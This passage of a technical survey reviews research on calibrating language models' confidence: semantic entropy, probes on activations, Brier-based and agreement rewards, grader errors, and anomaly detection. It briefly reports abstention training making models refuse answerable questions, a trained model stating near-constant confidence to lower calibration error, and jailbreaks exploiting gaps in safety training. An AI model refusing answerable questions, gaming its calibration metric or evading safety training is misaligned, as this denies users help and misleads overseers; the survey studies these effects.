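The opposite problem arises when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name an Australian city might answer "Sydney" four times, "Melbourne" three times and "Perth" three times. The semantic entropy is 1.09, higher than for the question about the capital, although every answer is right. In Dietterich's terms this uncertainty is aleatoric, since more training data would not reduce it. A system that rejects every question with high semantic entropy would needlessly reject this one.

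*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* describes a way to tell this kind of spread from ignorance. The system adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt and asks the question again. If the model has learned several valid answers, an earlier "Perth" should have little effect on the probabilities of the next answer. If it has not learned the answer, repeating a guess in the prompt can make that guess much more probable. A large change indicates epistemic uncertainty. The paper reports that this method can detect made-up answers to questions that have several valid answers, which a threshold on the log-probability cannot do.

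### Why pretraining can calibrate meanings

Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of the next token and makes no reference to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why it can still produce calibrated probabilities for them. They first turn the language model into a classifier by using a function B that assigns every possible answer z to a meaning. The confidence in meaning k is the total probability of the strings that express it:

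π(k) = Σ_{z: B(x,z) = k} P(z | x)

The prediction is the meaning with the largest total, and the model is semantically calibrated if its confidence in these predictions is calibrated.

Now suppose that on some set of questions the model has a confidence of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every string with the top meaning by 0.6/0.7, and that of every other string by 0.4/0.3. The wordings of each answer keep their relative probabilities, but the average log loss falls by

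0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model is calibrated on its top meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind, which depends only on the confidence, can lower the loss. This is true because the log loss is proper.

Their second step is an assumption that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. The question is then whether this adjustment is easy, given that the model produces text one token at a time. Let g be the probability that the answer will have the top meaning if it begins with a certain token. To carry out the adjustment, the model must multiply the probability of that first token by

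g × 0.6/0.7 + (1 − g) × 0.4/0.3

If Canberra is the top meaning, a neutral opening such as "The" might leave g at 0.7, so the probability of that opening would not change. The opening "Sydney" has a g of 0, so its probability would rise by a third. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network can already predict, before the first token, how likely it is to produce each meaning, a small addition to the network is enough to do this calculation. They have only partial proofs that training would produce this addition, so they call the whole mechanism a conjecture.

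The argument also depends on a looser form of the IID assumption, that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Otherwise, the model could have low loss on the text as a whole but high loss on those questions.

### What happens after pretraining

The theory predicts good calibration for pretrained models that answer directly. It does not predict good calibration after reinforcement learning, because the reward is not a proper loss, or with chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. On a hard mathematics problem, for example, the network usually cannot predict the final answer until it has worked through the steps.

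Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that had the most common meaning.

Nearly all the pretrained models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Wording style and accuracy made little difference. A weak model can be calibrated if its samples disagree as often as its top answer is wrong.

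Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B help to isolate the cause. The first was only pretrained, and the second was further trained on example answers. Both kinds of training use the log loss, and both versions were relatively well calibrated. The third version, which added direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the better answer in each of many pairs, was much more overconfident.

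More surprisingly, chain-of-thought made pretrained models underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. Post-trained models that used chain-of-thought were also underconfident on school mathematics, but overconfident on competition problems. A recalibration map fitted to one of these sets would therefore worsen calibration on the other.

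In a further test, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen models to predict the distribution of each model's answers to a school mathematics question from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated. The add-ons need no correct answers, so a developer could use them to anticipate poor calibration before collecting labels. But this evidence comes from one family of models and one set of questions.

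Current assistants are usually trained with reinforcement learning and reason before they answer, so they meet neither of the theory's conditions. They may still be calibrated on some tasks, but developers have to check this by testing them on labelled questions.

### Rewarding agreement only among right answers

Another option is to change the reward. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that wrong answers get 0 whether or not they agree with each other. Training can therefore produce a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer, the failure that semantic entropy cannot detect.

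Their method adds a second term to the reward. The system samples several answers to each question. For answer j, let Q_j be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p_j be the share of the other samples that agree with it. The reward is

Q_j + λ [ Q_j p_j + (1 − Q_j)(1 − p_j) ]

In the example with seven samples for Canberra and three for Sydney, each "Canberra" agrees with six of the other nine samples and gets a reward of 1 + 0.67λ. Each "Sydney" agrees with only two and gets 0.78λ. If the three wrong samples named three different cities, each would get λ. Training therefore concentrates samples on the right answer and spreads the wrong samples over different answers.

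The second term does not directly encourage accuracy. If every sample is wrong, the term is highest when the samples all differ. Yu and colleagues therefore start with a low λ and raise it during training, as correct answers become more common.

They trained three models on 10,000 questions from one data set and tested them on new questions from that set and from three others. The table gives averages over the four sets.

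| Model | ECE, original | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, both terms | AUROC, original | AUROC, correctness reward | AUROC, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The correctness reward alone hardly changed the average calibration error, but adding the second term reduced it by 35% to 57% compared with the original models. Accuracy was usually close to that of models trained for correctness alone. It fell most for Llama on the data set used for training, from 31% to 27%.

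These ECE values are not comparable with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues define confidence as exp(−semantic entropy). If seven samples share one meaning and three share another, this gives a confidence of 0.54 instead of 0.7, so a model with perfectly calibrated shares would look underconfident. The AUROC does not depend on how the entropy is converted into a confidence, so its increase is the clearer result. The method also helps only systems that draw several samples, because a system that generates a single wrong answer has no disagreement between answers to warn the user.

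### Two traps in measuring confidence

When the sample is small, the share of the most common meaning is too high on average. If a model is evenly split between Canberra and Sydney, ten samples usually won't split evenly, and the larger group will contain 62% of them on average, although the true share is 50%. Wang and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse, in which the winning bid at an auction tends to be too high. To correct for it, they choose the answer with one set of samples and measure its share in another. In this example, the second share is 50% on average. If one answer is slightly more probable than the other, the less probable one will sometimes be more common in the first set, so the new estimate is on average a little lower than the top answer's true share. The two estimates differ noticeably on hard questions with nearly tied answers and are almost the same on easy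 ones.

Another problem is that a score may not depend on the answer returned. Semantic entropy describes the question, so in the original example it is 0.61 whether the system returns "Canberra" or "Sydney". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows by simulation that the usual measures can fail to detect this. The simulation generated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and gave every answer a confidence equal to its question's chance of a right answer. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

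Such a score may be enough to decide which questions to reject. For checking a particular answer, the share of samples that agree with it is more informative, since it is 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney". Xia and colleagues tested ten other ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most gave similar values to different wordings of the same answer, as they should, but did poorly at giving different values to answers with different meanings.

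### Grading the answers

All these evaluations depend on knowing which answers are right. A taxonomist's label is enough to check the classification of an insect, but a right answer in free text can have many wordings, so researchers usually have a program compare each answer with a reference. Counting shared words is crude because an answer that adds "not" to the reference still shares almost all its words. In the summarisation test by Vashurin and colleagues, one uncertainty score appeared far better than all the others when the grade was based on word overlap, but it lost this advantage when a language model compared the meanings.

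Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 graded answers automatically, and only 14 of the 61 checked the grades against human judgement.

Even a fairly accurate grader can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, but the grader marks 10% of right answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as right. The measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, which suggests a calibration error of 0.085 when the true error is zero. Recalibrating with these grades would lower the confidence to 0.815 and build the grader's mistakes into the competence model.

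Random grading errors also lower the measured AUROC most for the best confidence scores. Suppose half the answers are right and a score ranks them all above the wrong ones. If the grader marks a random 10% of each group incorrectly, the measured AUROC falls from 1 to 0.90. A score no better than chance stays at 0.5, so the difference between the two shrinks.

Ilia and Aziz found a similar pattern in real data. They had people grade four small language models' answers to factual questions, then compared the results with those from automated graders of varying quality. For one Llama model on trivia questions, the best uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.92 with human grades. This fell to an average of 0.81 with good automated graders and 0.70 with mediocre ones. Some scores that did poorly with human grades did better with automated ones. For a Qwen model, the entropy of the sampled answers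 had an AUROC of 0.67 with human grades and 0.96 with bad automated ones.

Such an increase is possible when the grader's errors are related to the score. For example, a grader based on word overlap may mark long, correct answers as wrong because they contain many words that are not in the reference. Sequence probability is also lower for long answers, so it will seem to predict errors that the answers don't contain. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work that identified length as a common source of this distortion.

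A grader's overall agreement with people does not reveal this problem. Graders that agreed with people to a similar degree produced quite different rankings of the uncertainty scores. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend that developers check whether human and automated grades rank the scores in the same order on the questions and models they intend to use. In their experiments, about 100 human-graded answers for each combination of model and data set were enough to tell good graders from bad ones.

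## Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

Predicting whether an answer is right is a two-class problem, even when the answer is free text. A developer can run the language model on a few hundred questions, label each answer right (1) or wrong (0), and fit a predictor to these labels. The predictor's output is the competence score. If future questions come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, the certified thresholds described earlier apply unchanged. But people ask an assistant about almost anything, so a useful predictor also has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on.

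### What the predictor can use

While a language model reads or writes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The usual one is linear:

P(right | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector h might be the activations at the last token of the answer. The formula is Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of one. A probe needs only one generated answer, whereas semantic entropy needs several. However, a probe needs access to the activations, which companies rarely give to users of closed models.

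Another approach is to ask the model to judge its own answer. In a new prompt, the system shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct, True or False. The score is

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.08, the score is 0.90. Kadavath and colleagues tested this method in their 2022 paper.

The model can also state its confidence in its response, for example as "80%". This works with any system that produces text, and it is the only one of these scores that an ordinary user sees. But the model generates this number the same way it generates other text, so the number is accurate only if training has made it so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated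 confidence, or the reverse.

Probes should use graded answers that the model generated itself. Pairs of right and wrong answers from an existing dataset are easier to collect, but the model's activations on them can differ from its activations on its own text. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a direction learned from such pairs separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.943 on other pairs. On the model's own answers, its AUROC was 0.477, about chance.

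### Early tests on new questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from that original source and half from another, such as news articles or trivia. They used a random forest to predict whether each answer was correct from only seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They fitted it to 1,600 graded answers from the original source and 1,600 from a third source, which did not appear in the test. The table gives the coverage at two levels of accuracy, averaged over 20 choices of sources.

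| Competence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Predictor fitted to the original source | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Predictor fitted to both sources | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Graded answers from a third source helped even though the test questions came from another source. Still, at 80% accuracy the best predictor closed only 29% of the gap between the softmax probability and a perfect ranking, and at 90% it closed 18%. According to Kamath and colleagues, simply rejecting unfamiliar questions with an anomaly detector would have been too cautious, because the model answered many of them correctly.

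Researchers then found that probes often failed when the questions changed. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reports that probes for detecting made-up content did not transfer from one task to another. It suggests that each probe may have learned peculiarities of its own data, in which case training on many tasks would help, or that there may be no common signal to learn. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was close to 50% accurate on some other datasets, about the same as chance.

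*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also found that error detectors transferred poorly between datasets, and concluded that models do not represent truthfulness in one universal way. Within a dataset, performance could depend greatly on which part of the response the detector used. When a Llama model judged film reviews, the lowest logit anywhere in the response predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.55, while the lowest logit within the words of the answer reached 0.88.

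### Probes on new datasets and tasks

These studies differed in their features, prompts, labels and probes, so it was hard to tell which of these made a probe fragile. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 sets of features under matched conditions. They used seven datasets in three formats: short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. To test transfer, they trained a linear probe on one dataset and tested it on another, in the same format or a different one.

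The table gives AUROCs for some of the features. The first column averages over five language models and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so it is safer to compare the last two columns with each other than with the first.

| Features | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations, last token | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
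| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Highest token probability, averaged | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The lookback ratio compares the attention given to the prompt with the attention given to the text already generated. It worked as well as any other feature within a format, but it was little better than chance across formats. Internal variance consists of three numbers, two measuring how much the activations differ between layers and one giving the average entropy of the next token. Internal variance was less accurate on familiar data, but its accuracy hardly fell on other data. The difference in probe size is probably enough to explain this, since a probe with thousands of weights can learn what a right answer looks like in one format, but three weights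 are too few to learn much about the format.

Internal variance is still not a safe choice, because the ranking of the features changed substantially when Srey and colleagues repeated the transfer tests with Gemma-3-12B. Measures that reduce the activations to a single number were also unstable, because a high value could indicate a right answer on one dataset and a wrong one on another.

Later results confirm that how well a probe transfers to other datasets depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, the advantage was 18.9 percentage points on the dataset used for training and 15.2 points on others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse on average than the constant guess.

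Even a change of dataset within one subject can make error prediction worse. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tested probes that predict an error before the model starts its answer. Over 72 pairs of medical datasets, the average AUROC fell from 0.62 on the original dataset to 0.56 on the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. At 0.38, the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. For questions about a given passage, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

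Researchers disagree about whether more complex probes help. Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks generally transferred worse than linear probes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite for models with two to three billion parameters. Its neural probe, trained on trivia questions, scored 0.76 (chance is 0.5) on new trivia questions, 0.74 on a dataset of hallucinated answers and 0.65 on questions about obscure subjects.

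*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studied a related problem, may help explain the mixed results. It trained probes to recognise questions that have no answer. The probes transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems. But a probe for questions about things nobody knows had an AUROC of about 0.995 on its own dataset and only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. This suggests that there are several signals, each shared by some kinds of question. If the same is true of wrong answers, training on many kinds of question will help only with kinds similar to those included.

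Srey and colleagues found that training a probe on 128 to 256 graded answers was enough to achieve most of its performance on a given dataset. A developer with one well-defined task may therefore do better to grade 200 of the model's answers and train a probe on them than to look for a probe that works on every task.

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, instead makes the predictor less confident when a question is unfamiliar, as Dietterich recommends for classifiers. The method replaces the softmax with

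P(class i) = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

where z_i is the logit for class i. To find q, the method goes through the training examples from nearest to farthest and counts how many in a row have the same predicted class and a correct prediction. The number d falls from 1 to 0 as the distance to the nearest example grows. With q = 8 and logits of 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the probability that the answer is right is 0.91 when d is 1, 0.76 when d is 0.5 and 0.50 when d is 0. Schmaltz, who works for a company that develops this software, reports that the estimates are remarkably robust to distribution shift. The method still relies on distances between learned features, which often failed to reveal novel classes in images.

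### Correcting the model's judgement of itself

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used graded answers to correct the True/False score. Their method, multicalibration, requires the score to be right on average within each of many groups. Some groups were topics, and others were based on the model's chain-of-thought. A second language model read each chain and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or treated several answers as plausible.

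Their results on computer security questions show why calibrating by topic is not enough. After this calibration, answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, which is close. But when the model had treated several answers as plausible in its reasoning, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Overconfidence in the first group cancelled underconfidence in the second, as with the mature and young larvae. The reasoning can be used to separate the groups even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, as long as its features are related to errors.

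They tested the approach with Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on new questions from the benchmark used for calibration.

The transfer test applied a correction fitted on one benchmark to another, without using any of the second benchmark's grades. The language model and the True/False score stayed the same. The table gives the Brier score for all twelve combinations. The histogram correction is ordinary histogram binning, which ignores the groups.

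| Fitted on | Tested on | Uncorrected | Histogram | Reasoning groups | Reasoning and topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
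| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

The histogram correction made the score worse than no correction in five of the twelve cases. This happened only once with reasoning groups, whether or not they were combined with topics. Reasoning groups alone transferred better than reasoning groups combined with topics in eleven cases, perhaps because "expresses uncertainty" means much the same on any benchmark, whereas topics found in one benchmark may not fit the questions in another.

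All five failures of the histogram involve PopQA. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but 21% of those in PopQA, so a correction fitted on one dataset assumes the wrong average accuracy for the other. This resembles label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. If half the PopQA answers with a given score are right, then by the formula given earlier, about 95% of the MMLU answers with that score should be right.

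Most of the improvement from the histogram fitted on MMLU itself came from getting the average confidence right. The histogram lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.83, the model's actual accuracy, would have lowered it to 0.139. The transferred correction with reasoning and topics did better than such a constant confidence in seven of the twelve cases and worse in five, again all involving PopQA. A developer who moves a predictor to new questions should therefore grade at least a small sample of the model's answers to them. A hundred would be enough to estimate the accuracy to within about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence.

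### Why models guess

A predictor added afterwards leaves the language model unchanged. Developers can also try to train the model itself to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but the usual rewards favor guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average. "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher average score whenever p is above 0. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as a reason training keeps producing overconfident models. Most benchmarks score answers the same way, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to train the model to abstain.

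Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining alone produces errors, even if the training text contains none. They reason that if a model rarely generated false statements, it could be used to tell true statements from false ones, so a model must make errors wherever the two are hard to tell apart.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Consider a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. Use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If m is this classifier's error rate, then

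2m = (share of valid items rejected) + (share of errors accepted)

Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the second share is at most the model's probability of generating one of the accepted errors. Now let δ be the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training text give to the set of accepted statements. The first share is then at most δ plus the model's probability of generating any rejected statement. The rejected valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that probability, and the rest comes from rejected errors. Adding up gives

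probability of generating an error ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

δ is a calibration error at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to keep it small because, as Nakkiran and colleagues argue, an easy adjustment would otherwise lower the loss. If δ is 0.02, there are a hundred possible errors for every valid statement, and the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, then at least 37% of the generated statements are errors. Classification is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people.

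The theorem does not make errors inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues accept. A system that looks answers up in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" generates no false statements. The bound allows this because the system's output is very different from the training text, which makes δ large. The bound is also weak for assistants, because post-training often worsens calibration and so increases δ. The theorem explains why a pretrained model starts out guessing, but the argument about rewards is needed to explain why the guessing continues.

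They propose changing the scoring. The instructions would include a threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, so an answer with probability p of being correct scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction. One objection is that the rule determines when the model should abstain but does not give it an accurate p. Another is that the right t depends on the use, since a brainstorming tool and a medical adviser need different thresholds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would add a calibration score to every benchmark result, which is compatible with the new scoring and avoids choosing one threshold for everyone.

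Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaces its wrong answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, cites one team that found the skill of abstaining to be independent of the task and another that found it hard to transfer to new domains and models. The survey also cites evidence that this training can make models refuse questions they could have answered.

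### Adding a Brier reward

A reward can also make an accurate stated confidence the best strategy. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the confidence the model states. Suppose the reward is r + 1 − (s − r)², which adds a Brier term to the usual reward. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q + 1 − [(s − q)² + q(1 − q)] = 1 + q² − (s − q)²

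For any answer, a confidence of s = q maximizes the expected reward. This maximum is 1 + q², which increases with q, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With r alone, the stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so nothing keeps it accurate. With the Brier term alone, the best expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which equals 1 both when q is 1 and when q is 0. The model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

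Mehul Damani and colleagues had already used such a reward in 2025 to train models that reason before they answer and state a single confidence at the end. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state two confidences, one before the reasoning and another after the answer. During training, the model generates several responses to each question. If six of eight are right, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all eight, because the model has only the question as input when it states that confidence. The target for the second is 1 in the six right responses and 0 in the two wrong ones.

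They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models, without further training, on GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short but very difficult factual questions). The table gives the model's ECE before this training and after training with the right-or-wrong reward, with that reward plus a single Brier term, and with CALIBER. The last two columns are for CALIBER, using its second confidence.

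| Model and test | ECE, before | ECE, right-or-wrong | ECE, one Brier term | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78% |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 38% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 63% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.669 | 5% |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 82% |
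| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.731 | 58% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 57% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.673 | 5% |

The right-or-wrong reward raised the calibration error in all eight rows, and a Brier term lowered it in all eight. The improvement extended to questions unrelated to mathematics, with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics, CALIBER's accuracy was 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points below that of models trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The mathematics figures are probably slightly too good, because Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its results on the same test questions.

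Calibration still got worse on most of the new tests, especially on SimpleQA. The models answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 5% would have had a Brier score of about 0.05. CALIBER scored 0.163 with the smaller model and 0.214 with the larger one. With the smaller model, it also did slightly worse than a constant on GPQA. On TriviaQA, AUROC was at least as high as on mathematics, but ECE was three to five times higher. The stated probabilities could still rank the answers but were too far from the accuracy on TriviaQA. Recalibration on a few hundred graded trivia answers could correct much of this error.

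To test whether the choice of targets mattered, the researchers swapped them. The confidence before the reasoning then had to predict the individual outcome, and the confidence after it had to predict the average. The results were mixed on mathematics, but on the three other sets the swap gave both models a higher ECE. For the larger model on TriviaQA, for example, it was 0.256 instead of 0.111. With the original targets, the models' confidence also depended somewhat on their reasoning. On the new tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points after reasoning that led to a right answer and fell by 4 after reasoning that led to a wrong one.

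One comparison method in the same study, in which the model stated its confidence only before reasoning, shows why ECE alone is a poor training goal. With the larger model, this method's ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508. The model had learned to state nearly the same confidence for every question.

### What developers report about current models

All these experiments used small or medium-sized models with open weights, or models that the researchers trained themselves. Developers publish little about the calibration of the strongest commercial systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These documents all gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The GPT-4 report described earlier did include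 calibration results, but later reports did not. The review is illustrative rather than exhaustive, and developers have released stronger models since.

Developers could easily correct the omission for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, where the benchmarks already grade each answer as right or wrong. They would only have to record a confidence for each answer. Any comparison between older and newer models should also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, because calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises. If a model always states 99% confidence, its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE still falls from 0.39 to 0.09 when its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%.

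### Predictors age

A predictor fitted to one version of a language model may not work well for the next. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using open models with published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of pretraining. To make a predictor, they lightly fine-tuned early checkpoints to state their confidence. They then applied the same fine-tuning to later checkpoints, which had learned more facts.

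For later checkpoints of the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters, the predictor trained on the early checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.860 on trivia questions, compared with 0.898 for a predictor trained on the later checkpoints themselves. But reusing the early checkpoint's confidences, without looking at the new answers, did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.832. Most questions that were easy or hard for the early checkpoint remain so for later ones, so the old confidences still rank them fairly well.

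The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not. On these, the reused confidences had an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. The old predictor reached 0.688, and the one trained on later checkpoints reached 0.827. Agreement between the model's possible answers, which requires no training, reached 0.808. On later checkpoints of the smaller Olmo model, however, the trained predictor did slightly better than agreement.

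Another experiment shows that a predictor that performs well on one checkpoint of a language model may fail on the next. The researchers trained a predictor with true labels for one checkpoint and random labels for the following one. The predictor usually became useless on the second checkpoint but remained just as good on the first, which shows that many different predictors can fit one checkpoint equally well. Training on several checkpoints at once made the predictors more robust.

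Using a separate model as the judge does not avoid the problem either. A judge based on Qwen3-8B did about as well as the best predictor on answers from the smaller Olmo model. It did worse than that predictor on answers from the two larger models, probably because it could correctly answer fewer of the questions itself.

These tests used pretraining checkpoints, but an update to a commercial assistant also changes its post-training, which can alter its confidence without changing which questions it can answer correctly. After an update, a developer can reuse the held-out questions, but the new model has to answer them and someone has to grade its answers.

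## Unfamiliar prompts: anomaly detection for language models

Probes and recalibration maps work best on questions like those used to fit them, so a competence model should also recognise questions of other kinds. In the stream survey, the anomaly detector did this by comparing each photograph with the training photographs. With a language model, it is hard to decide what to compare a prompt with.

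### The missing reference distribution

An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is under a reference distribution, which describes the inputs that count as normal. For the insect classifier, this is the distribution behind the 5,400 training photographs. A language model has several possible reference distributions. The first is that of its pretraining text, which covers much of the web and includes at least a little of almost everything, even misspellings and nonsense. The second is that of its post-training data, which is much smaller but determines much of how the assistant behaves. The third is that of users' prompts, which change from month to month.

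A prompt can be normal under one of these distributions and unusual under another. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley et al., 2026) suggests that their content is familiar to the pretrained model but may be rare in the safety training data.

A developer who chooses the pretraining text may still be unable to use it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that companies often keep this text secret and that calculations over all of it would take too much computation. A sample small enough to handle could easily be biased, because the text is so varied.

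The model's own probability for a prompt is an unreliable measure of how unfamiliar the prompt is, even though pretraining fits the model to text. Long prompts have low probabilities, as do prompts with names and numbers in them, and post-training distorts the probabilities further. Even a correct p(x) can be a poor guide to whether an input is foreign, as the example with two normal distributions showed.

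Large models remove a different obstacle, the lack of features to represent a new object. Dietterich argues that a large language model can represent nearly everything its designers know about, which should help anomaly detection. He adds that what the model has learned may still be unreliable.

### Four hard cases

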